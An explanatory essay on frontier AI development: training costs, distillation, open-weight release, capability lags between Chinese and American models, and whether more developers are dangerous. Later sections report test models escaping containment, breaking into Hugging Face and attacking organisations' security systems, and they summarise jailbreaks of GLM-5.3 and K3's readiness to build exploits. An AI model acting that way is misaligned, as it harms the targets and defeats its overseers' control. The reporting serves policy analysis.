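# Does wider access to frontier AI training create a problem, and when is restricting a model's release justified?

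## Training a frontier model and releasing one

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached by a given date. Its developer is the organisation that trained it. Frontier developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and, a little behind them, Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba. As more organisations learn to train models close to the frontier, researchers and governments disagree about whether the growing number of developers is itself dangerous, and about when a developer should withhold a finished model from some or all of the public. Both disputes depend on how developers train and release these models.

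### What training produces

Training sets a language model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces from any input. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives passages from an enormous body of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of one). The training program measures the error in each prediction and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it is still a poor assistant. It becomes a better one through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this later stage with teaching models to solve science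 problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless.

When training ends, the weights stop changing and can be saved as a file. Anyone with that file, suitable hardware and the necessary code can run the model. Moonshot's flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at any one step, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model is harder because the weights must be held in the fast memory of many AI chips at once. A home computer cannot do this, but a company or university could rent machines that can.

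### Compute, data and staff

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A large run today takes something like 10^26 of them, a one followed by 26 zeros. To turn operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the total by what one chip gets through in an hour and multiply by the hourly rent:

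cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Their reference chip, Nvidia's H800, peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. They assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 percent of that peak and that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. At middle values of 25 percent and $2, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. Across the full ranges, the cost varies from roughly $120 million to $560 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts similar costs, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. The most expensive known runs in that data cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

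Developers spend less on a model's final training run than on the research that leads to it. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. The share spent on final runs was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. So a price quoted for "training the model" usually leaves out most of what the developer paid to find out how to train it. A later developer that already knows which ideas work may not have to repeat all of that spending.

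Compute is also a loose guide to capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain to better algorithms and warns that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, used alone, would miss some capable models. Epoch AI once projected, from the trend at the time, that about 30 notable models would exceed that threshold by the start of 2027. Because that projection counts only models above the threshold, it leaves out several Claude models that belong in a count of frontier models.

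Pretraining needs vast amounts of text. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that, among models with public weights, training data per active weight grew by a factor of 3.1 a year from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning needs tasks on which attempts can be scored reliably. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training with tasks from hundreds of domains and a shared system for checking the quality of the practice environments.

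Developers can also train a model on another model's outputs. This is called distillation, and it costs less than developing the same abilities from scratch. It requires the other model's outputs but not its weights, so a paying customer can attempt it. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the staff's work into research and engineering, which covers the code, the infrastructure and the supervision of training. In a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI found that hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of development cost, and that research staff's pay made up a further part. An organisation with the money for chips therefore still has to find people who know how to use them.

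### Changing a finished model

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from already-trained weights. It makes the same kind of small adjustments, usually on far less data, so it costs far less. K3.1 Pro is an expensive example. Moonshot made it by giving an earlier model, Kimi K3, a large amount of additional reinforcement learning, and the score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95 to 61.2 percent. Hobbyists and small firms fine-tune more cheaply, to adapt a model to a language or a trade. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to a count from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, cited in 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

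The same technique can alter a model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help. Some safeguards are in the weights, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, and staff or software that watch accounts for suspicious use. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model has less dangerous ability to begin with. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of K3.1 Pro. How a developer releases a model determines which of these measures still work once others have it.

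### Forms of release

Restricting release means withholding a model's weights, limiting who may use it, or delaying either kind of access. The strictest option is to let only the developer use the model. The developer can then log every use, retrain the model or switch it off, and outsiders may not know it exists. Anthropic had not disclosed three of its internal models, from August, September and November 2026, until it put them on a chart in December. The November model scored well above anything Anthropic had released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

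A developer can instead give only selected customers access to a model. In 2023, some of Microsoft's business customers could use GPT-4's ability to handle images before OpenAI had made it widely available. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) mentions this example in passing and recommends similar arrangements for outside researchers and auditors. If the weights stay on machines that the developer controls, it knows who each user is, can monitor what they do, can change the model, and can end one customer's access without affecting the others. It cannot take back what a customer has already learned or built with the model.

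With a public service, anyone who opens an account can use the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. A closed model is one that people can use only through a service its developer controls. Seger and colleagues note that this lets the developer enforce rules on users and run safety filters. The developer can also replace the model overnight or retire it. Monitoring is weaker than with a short list of customers, because there are too many users to know individually and a banned user may come back under another name. The model's answers are also available to everyone, including people who want to distill it.

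Publishing the weights produces an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October 2026, then published the weights on 4 November. For the twelve days in between, it had all the controls of a closed model. It still has them over its own service, but it can't monitor, update or recall copies that run on other people's machines. An open-weight model need not be open source, since the standard definition of open source also requires information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied this information. Without it, users can run and modify a model but can't repeat its training.

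### Who can train and who can use

Arguments about the spread of AI often confuse who can train a strong model with who can use one, though the two groups can be very different. If a state trains a frontier model in secret and keeps it to itself, the world has one more capable developer, but the public can do nothing new. When a company that already trains frontier models publishes the weights of an equally good one, the number of developers stays the same, but the model may reach millions of people who could never have raised $200 million for a training run.

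Real figures are consistent with this. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for the smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, and these small models were far from the frontier. Even so, models trained by one company reached a very wide public. Hugging Face now hosts more than 3 million public models, but Lambert and Brand (2026) identify only about 1,500 mainline open models as the foundation of that ecosystem.

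The distinction between training and release matters for policy because a given measure usually affects only one of them. Limits on the sale of advanced chips affect who can train a model. Withholding weights or screening customers affects who can use a particular model, but doesn't stop another developer from training an equally capable one. Release can make training easier, since other developers can start from published weights at lower cost or distil a public service's answers into their own models. Even so, the claim that too many organisations can train strong models doesn't by itself justify keeping any particular model from the public.

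### Why the frontier needs a date

A frontier-equivalent model is one that matches the frontier of a stated date, whoever trained it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the strongest closed model available to the public was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. The strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337, and the strongest American open-weight model was Amazon Ergo, with 323. The first closed model to reach Ergo's level was Claude Fable 5, 177 days earlier, in June. Ergo is therefore roughly frontier-equivalent for June 2026, but 45 points short of the December frontier. If a rule written in June had banned publishing "frontier-equivalent" weights without stating a date, it would have covered a model like Ergo at the time but might not have by December.

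These rankings are approximate. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that when K3.1 Pro first appeared as a service, a different Artificial Analysis index placed it two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and below only Claude Opus 5.5. Raschka's index has it about level with Fable 5.1. Both indexes leave out unreleased models, so if Anthropic's internal model from November is as strong as its chart indicates, the frontier is already ahead of any model the public can use.

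A model's release date also doesn't determine whether it is dangerous, because a model that has fallen far behind the frontier can still do everything it could at release. If it could help a novice make a weapon then, it still can, and more people may now be running it. That is why Seger and colleagues base their case for restriction on what a model enables people to do. In 2023 they judged that existing models arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks, but they expected some later ones to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. One of their examples was a model that makes known biological weapons easier for non-experts to obtain. They wanted developers to consider what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning as well as at release.

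That reasoning does not depend on how many organisations can train such a model. It is compatible with the view that more developers are not a problem in themselves, but that a model may warrant restriction, whoever trained it, if it enables something like developing a biological weapon.

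## How the ability to train spreads

Once a developer has trained a model to some level of performance, the cost of matching it starts to fall. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) modelled the effects of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* and found that every developer benefits, including the richest. The number of capable developers can therefore grow while the same few companies stay ahead.

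### Falling costs

Chips do more arithmetic per dollar each year, and better algorithms need less arithmetic for the same result. In the notation of Pilz and colleagues, an investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, and those operations yield a performance of p = f_a(b). Performance as a function of money is therefore

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time. Reaching a fixed level of performance takes less and less money, so more actors can do it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more and more performance. This performance effect, as they call it, helps the largest investors as much as anyone. By performance they mean a directly measured quantity, such as a model's error in predicting text. Abilities such as solving programming problems can appear abruptly as that error shrinks.

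The cost of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen sharply, which puts it within reach of more people. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that.

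The model itself leaves the speed of the fall open. If costs fall by a constant factor g every year, a run that costs C0 today will cost, after t years,

C(t) = C0 / g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold each year. The table applies that estimate to a hypothetical $300 million training run. Effective compute is the number of operations the same result would have taken with the algorithms of year zero.

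| Years later | Cost of matching the original run | Effective compute that $300 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300 million | 1 × |
| 1 | $50 million | 6 × |
| 2 | $8.3 million | 36 × |
| 3 | $1.4 million | 216 × |

This is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on g. Pilz and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the compute required for image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, the $300 million run would still cost $119 million after one year and $47 million after two. The price performance of AI chips has also doubled roughly every two years, and combining that with the sixfold gain lowers the cost after one year to about $35 million. These figures cover only the final run, which Denain and Wu found to be the smaller part of developers' compute spending.

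Anthropic trained its 2026 models with modest compute, which is consistent with fast algorithmic progress. Kaplan wrote in December that this progress has been the main source of the recent growth in capabilities. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company with more chips can still expect to find the next improvements sooner.

The simple version of the model assumes that everyone gets the improvements at once, an assumption Pilz and colleagues relax later in the paper. Large investors employ more researchers, keep some of their methods private and have raised their spending faster than others, and each of these widens their lead. Their lead narrows when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been above 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending has barely improved them for two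 decades, and small developers have long since caught up. Similarly, the cost of reproducing any fixed ability, including a dangerous one, keeps falling even if the frontier advances.

### Learning from other developers

Waiting for costs to fall is slow for a developer far behind in compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). By the cost formula, a developer with budget B must wait t = ln(C0/B) ÷ ln g years, where C0 is the original budget and g is the yearly gain. With a tenth of the original budget and a sixfold yearly gain, the wait is about 15 months. The best Chinese models have trailed by less than this on most measures, so their developers probably have other ways of reducing costs.

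Distillation is the best documented of these. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The distilled version with 32 billion weights scored 62.1 percent and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8, so a small model loses much of the original's ability. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and by a factor of several hundred or more on a mathematics test. This wide gap suggests that distillation saves far more compute on narrow skills than on broad ability. Epoch tentatively estimates that the saving for broad ability is severalfold, probably less than tenfold.

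Even a several-fold saving from distillation would shorten a follower's wait considerably. If distillation saved a factor of three, the tenfold shortfall above would shrink to about 3.3, which falling costs would cover in eight months. A factor of five would bring the wait under five months. Distillation also needs relatively little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But the follower needs access to a teacher model, and a company can keep its best model to itself or offer it only to selected customers. Distillation also doesn't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to build the practice tasks and the systems for running them.

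A developer can also start from published weights and skip pretraining. DeepSeek did this when it used Qwen2.5 as the student. Moonshot did it with its own Kimi K3 to make K3.1 Pro, and anyone else with K3's weights and enough money could have attempted the same thing. Pilz and colleagues point out that publication lets others past the investment barrier. The newcomer learns how to improve an existing model, but it depends on somebody publishing the next base model unless it learns to pretrain one itself.

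Methods spread through papers, gossip and the mere news that something works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch estimates that one of these, R1, took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Even a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need about three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could learn everything by copying. Leading developers read the open literature too, so published methods also help them.

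Staff carry methods with them when they change jobs. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, a French developer with much less compute, but others have moved to the leading developers, which pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch doubts that copying methods and hiring staff could together make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

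### Training pooled across many sites

Pooling would let groups without a large data centre combine the machines they have. The difficulty is that chips ordinarily exchange their adjustments to the weights after every training step, over links much faster than the public internet. Pooled training reduces this communication by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes.

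Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, which is about 1/1,700 of a run of 10^26. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered machines, because they can generate attempts at a task and send back only the results. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, starting from weights that Alibaba had published.

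Pooled training runs may have grown a great deal since then, but by late 2026 they had not produced a leading model. The models near the top of that autumn's rankings each came from a single company that owned or rented large amounts of compute. For now, pooling is a weak reason to expect frontier training to spread beyond such companies.

### How far behind the followers are

The usual measure of how quickly others follow is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Open-weight models are convenient to measure because outsiders can test them freely. Many of the best also come from Chinese developers with less compute than the American leaders, though some American companies publish weights too.

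Any general lag needs a general scale. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using a method from educational testing, which scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains. Each model has a single capability c, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it, and the slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the observed scores. The models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, and nobody has to choose each benchmark's weight by hand.

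In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026, it put the lag since January at four months, or 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

One extra month is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because Epoch re-estimates the index as results come in, which shifts the scores. OpenAI's o3 had about 144 points in the October data and 147 in the later data, while GPT-5 stayed at 150, so the gap between them halved although neither model had changed. Individual scores are also uncertain. GPT-5.5 scored 158, with an interval of 155 to 166, which is wider than the gap between open and closed models.

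A separate analysis measured the lag on each of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, instead of combining them into one scale. It set thresholds on each benchmark, mostly five percentage points apart, and measured the time from the first closed model to cross a threshold to the first open-weight one. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Based on about 110 such measurements, the lag in 2026 was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

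The US government's estimate is similar to the private one. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, and was about eight months behind the American frontier overall. The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in hacking.

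In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, argue that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones faster each time. They divide recent history into eras that each began with an advance by a closed developer. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools).

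That measures how long a particular closed model stays unmatched, which differs from the lag behind the current frontier because closed developers keep releasing newer models. When Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Cloutier and colleagues found that the average interval between the leaders' releases fell from 213 days in the earliest era to 51 in the latest. So the time to match each era's first model could halve even if followers stayed about as many months behind the newest one.

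### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, many people concluded that China no longer lagged behind the US in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model with earlier estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes the title of a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, "China has caught up in frontier AI".

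K3 competes with the best models in some kinds of coding but trails far behind them in hard mathematics. It came first in a ranking of web-page design based on human preferences, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But it solved only about 39 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90 percent.

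Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, none of which covered biology, chemistry or hacking. Two thirds tested vision or agents. By scaling01's count, K3 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

Using early results, scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 for K3 on the Epoch index, with a 90 percent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That score falls between those of two OpenAI models from February and March 2026, which puts K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The same method gave a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, because more than half of that index was agentic tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 is strong. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought K3 was at least four months behind overall and guessed six. K3 is better described as months behind than as "caught up", though its coding results are real and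 matter to the many people who use models mainly for code.

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index that tracks progress over time. Insiders cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) say Kimi K4 may not appear until mid-2027 if Moonshot loses access to computing abroad.

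### Why the lag can look too short

Developers can train models for public tests. Sometimes the test questions are already in the model's training data. Perhaps more often, a developer builds reinforcement learning tasks that closely resemble a well-known benchmark, which Cloutier and colleagues consider easy to do. Either way, the score rises more than the ability it is supposed to measure. Every developer has some reason to train for tests, but followers have more reason than leaders if they rely on good scores to win attention.

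On 23 October 2026, Willison reported, K3.1 Pro had 55 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 3 behind Claude Opus 5.5. On 27 October, within days of K3.1 Pro's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a version that gives 60 percent of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and K3.1 Pro dropped to 46. The whole drop can't be attributed to secrecy, because the new version also added two benchmarks, removed three and reweighted the rest. But the drop is in the direction that the comparison of public and private benchmarks would suggest.

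Private tests, by contrast, can overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers the score. OpenAI has had access to some FrontierMath material, which could raise closed models' scores on that benchmark. The true lag may therefore lie between the public and private figures. For ordinary work, it could also be longer than either. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, in part because Anthropic has built better tools around it.

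Most lags are measured from one public release to another. This can also understate the lag in the ability to train, because a developer may finish training a model long before releasing it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but the public got a model of that class, Fable 5, only in June. If a closed developer holds a model back for three months and a follower releases its own as soon as it is ready, a four-month lag between releases means a seven-month lag in the ability to train. Safety testing accounts for some of the delay, so followers may appear to be catching up partly because they test less.

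The lags above are also backward-looking, since they measure how long ago the frontier was where the followers are now. How long the followers will take to reach today's frontier can only be forecast. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot or Z.ai would match Mythos Preview about 8.6 to 8.8 months after its April announcement, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months. This projection is well above the lag measured for K3.

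### How much of the progress is distillation

Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Nearly everyone in this debate thinks distillation helped Chinese developers, but they disagree about how much those developers would have achieved without it. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, credits them with world-class researchers, substantial compute and strong pretrained models of their own. It thinks distillation lowers the cost of the last and most expensive stretch, from a strong base model to a near-frontier one. If so, distillation could account for a small part of a Chinese model's capabilities but a large part of its advantage over American open-weight models.

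The compute figures are consistent with that view but don't confirm it. Epoch's data give GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150 and a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, has a score of 148 and an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh as many. A sixfold yearly efficiency gain would account for a factor of about 2.3 in the time between the two models, which leaves nearly a factor of five unexplained. Distillation on the scale that Epoch considers plausible could account for most of that remaining factor, but so could good engineering or training aimed at the benchmarks. The estimate for GPT-5 could also be wrong.

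Trends over time have the same weakness. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation is one possible explanation. Another is that catching up may be easier than leading, because the leaders have already shown which directions work. Also, scaling01 had picked out the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, which by itself makes the trend look steeper.

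A cleaner test of how much distillation helps would be to cut off access to the teacher models and see how far the student models fall behind. American companies are now making distillation harder, but the US government is also restricting access to chips, and KIberblick attributes the expected delays at Moonshot and Z.ai to both. If their next models are late, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

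### How many developers can follow

By a rough count from Epoch's May 2026 data, at least six developers had reached the level of GPT-5, the frontier in August 2025: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba. Z.ai scored 149.94 against GPT-5's 150, a difference within the uncertainty, so seven is an equally fair count.

By the autumn, fewer companies held the top places and more were close behind. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places on the new Artificial Analysis index, and Google came next with 50 points. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) also lists Xiaomi and DeepSeek among the developers whose models K3.1 Pro had just overtaken on the old index. With Amazon, whose Ergo matched the June frontier, that makes ten companies at or within about a year of the frontier, all of them American or Chinese. The true number is probably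 a little higher, since this counts only developers that appear in these rankings.

A lag of a few months therefore applies to a small group of well-funded firms. Several are among the world's largest technology companies. The smaller Chinese ones are short of compute by comparison. An assessment carried by the podcast PodRocket, based on conversations with most of the main Chinese developers, describes them as heavily limited by resources. It cites Epoch's estimates that Google has about 25 percent of AI compute, Meta and OpenAI 11 percent each, and Anthropic 6 percent, all far above any Chinese developer's share. Yet even Moonshot relied on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres to develop K3, according to a report that KIberblick cites.

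New developers can still join the group near the frontier. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, wrote that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to get near the best open-weight models (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some of them had started work on such models only after DeepSeek's success. They had money, engineers and published work to learn from. In the illustration above, matching last year's frontier costs $50 million. Many companies and most governments could afford that, yet only about ten developers are near the frontier, so the price of the final run is evidently not the only thing keeping the others out.

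## The case that more developers are not in themselves a danger

About ten companies can now train models at or within a year of the frontier, and falling costs should let others join them. Whether that is dangerous depends on what another developer adds. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, took a firm view in 2023, in reply to a white paper that proposed licensing frontier models. Models are mathematical functions that do nothing until somebody uses them, Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, so "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". In premises, and applied to a growing number of developers, the argument goes like this:

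1. A model contributes to serious harm only if it has a dangerous capability, someone is willing and able to use that capability, and the defences against it fail.
2. A developer that only matches a level others have already reached creates no new capability.
3. Training a model doesn't make anyone want to do harm, and doesn't give a would-be attacker access to the model.
4. Training a model doesn't weaken anybody's defences.
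5. Another developer at an existing level therefore supplies none of the things that serious harm requires.

If this argument is right, anyone who objects to the growing number of developers has to point to a particular capability, actor or release, rather than to the number alone. The fifth line follows logically from the other four. Those four are empirical claims, and events in 2026 have tested most of them.

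### Testing the premises

Howard assumed that harm begins with a person who misuses the model. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing it. Anthropic then reported that its own models had got onto the open internet and attacked the security systems of three organisations. Neither company noticed until days or weeks later, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. These attacks began with the developers' own systems, not with a malicious customer. The first premise holds only if "someone" includes a developer, or a model that its developer has failed to contain. This broader reading weakens the argument somewhat, because every new developer runs its own tests and can have its own accidents.

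Whether a follower creates a new capability depends on which capability is measured. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. A developer can therefore be further along in a dangerous field than its general ranking suggests, so "an existing level" has to mean the level in that field.

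By that stricter standard, Kimi K3 still added no new hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests that CAISI ran with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the first, K3 had to turn 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker take over the target. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable finished six and seven times out of ten.

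Moonshot did help attackers, though, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits (working attacks on a software flaw) or carrying out offensive operations in the tests. To measure the American models at full strength, the institutes had to switch off their safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. An attacker may get more from a weaker model that cooperates than from a stronger one that refuses. But this help came from Moonshot's decision to offer K3 to the public with weak safeguards. Attackers would have gained nothing if the company had trained the same model and kept it in-house.

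This reply holds only if new developers behave reasonably well or rules make them do so. If nearly every new developer released models with weak safeguards, the releases would be to blame and not the number of developers, but more developers would still mean more such releases.

Recent evidence on this is not encouraging. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards also allowed help with exploits. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested its successor in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against the protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and two Chinese developers are a small sample. Still, the government institutes' findings are consistent with the paper's.

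Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came closest to objecting to the number of developers itself. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes that a small number of actors control the strongest models and that governments can intervene with them. He thought K3 would completely change this if Moonshot published the weights. If a new developer keeps its model closed, a government can still regulate its accounts, filters and staff, so adding one more developer doesn't end government control. Clark's main worry is therefore about a release, though more developers spread over more countries are also harder to supervise.

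The premise about defences is the strongest of the four. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard who once led public policy for the developer Stability AI, listed several defences that operate outside any model. Banks can block payments, security companies can fix software flaws, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control who buys them. None of these becomes weaker when another company trains a model. The defence that developers themselves provide is an exception, because banning a customer for suspicious use achieves little once a rival with an equally good model accepts the same customer.

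### Power, competition and scrutiny

Supporters of a wide field of developers also think it does good, and their main argument is about power. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm. For example, nobody can build a computer that works normally but cannot send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee for AI would therefore have to keep the public away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow service. The developer's staff, and anyone who stole the model, would still have full access to it.

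Howard then argued that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, licensing is unnecessary, because liability law already deals with people who misuse ordinary tools. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he argued, licensing would give it to a few companies, and everyone who craves power would have a reason to buy or steal access, or to work their way into those companies. The companies could also use their models to build better ones, so their lead would grow.

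Parts of this argument have held up poorly. Howard expected that people with gaming computers could train models together over the internet, making limits on training compute unenforceable, but pooled training had not produced a leading model by late 2026. He also thought society had time, citing a forecast of a less than 1 percent chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. His dilemma doesn't depend on either prediction, but it arises only if regulators demand a guarantee for every model. A rule that withheld only a few models because of specific capabilities would concentrate much less power.

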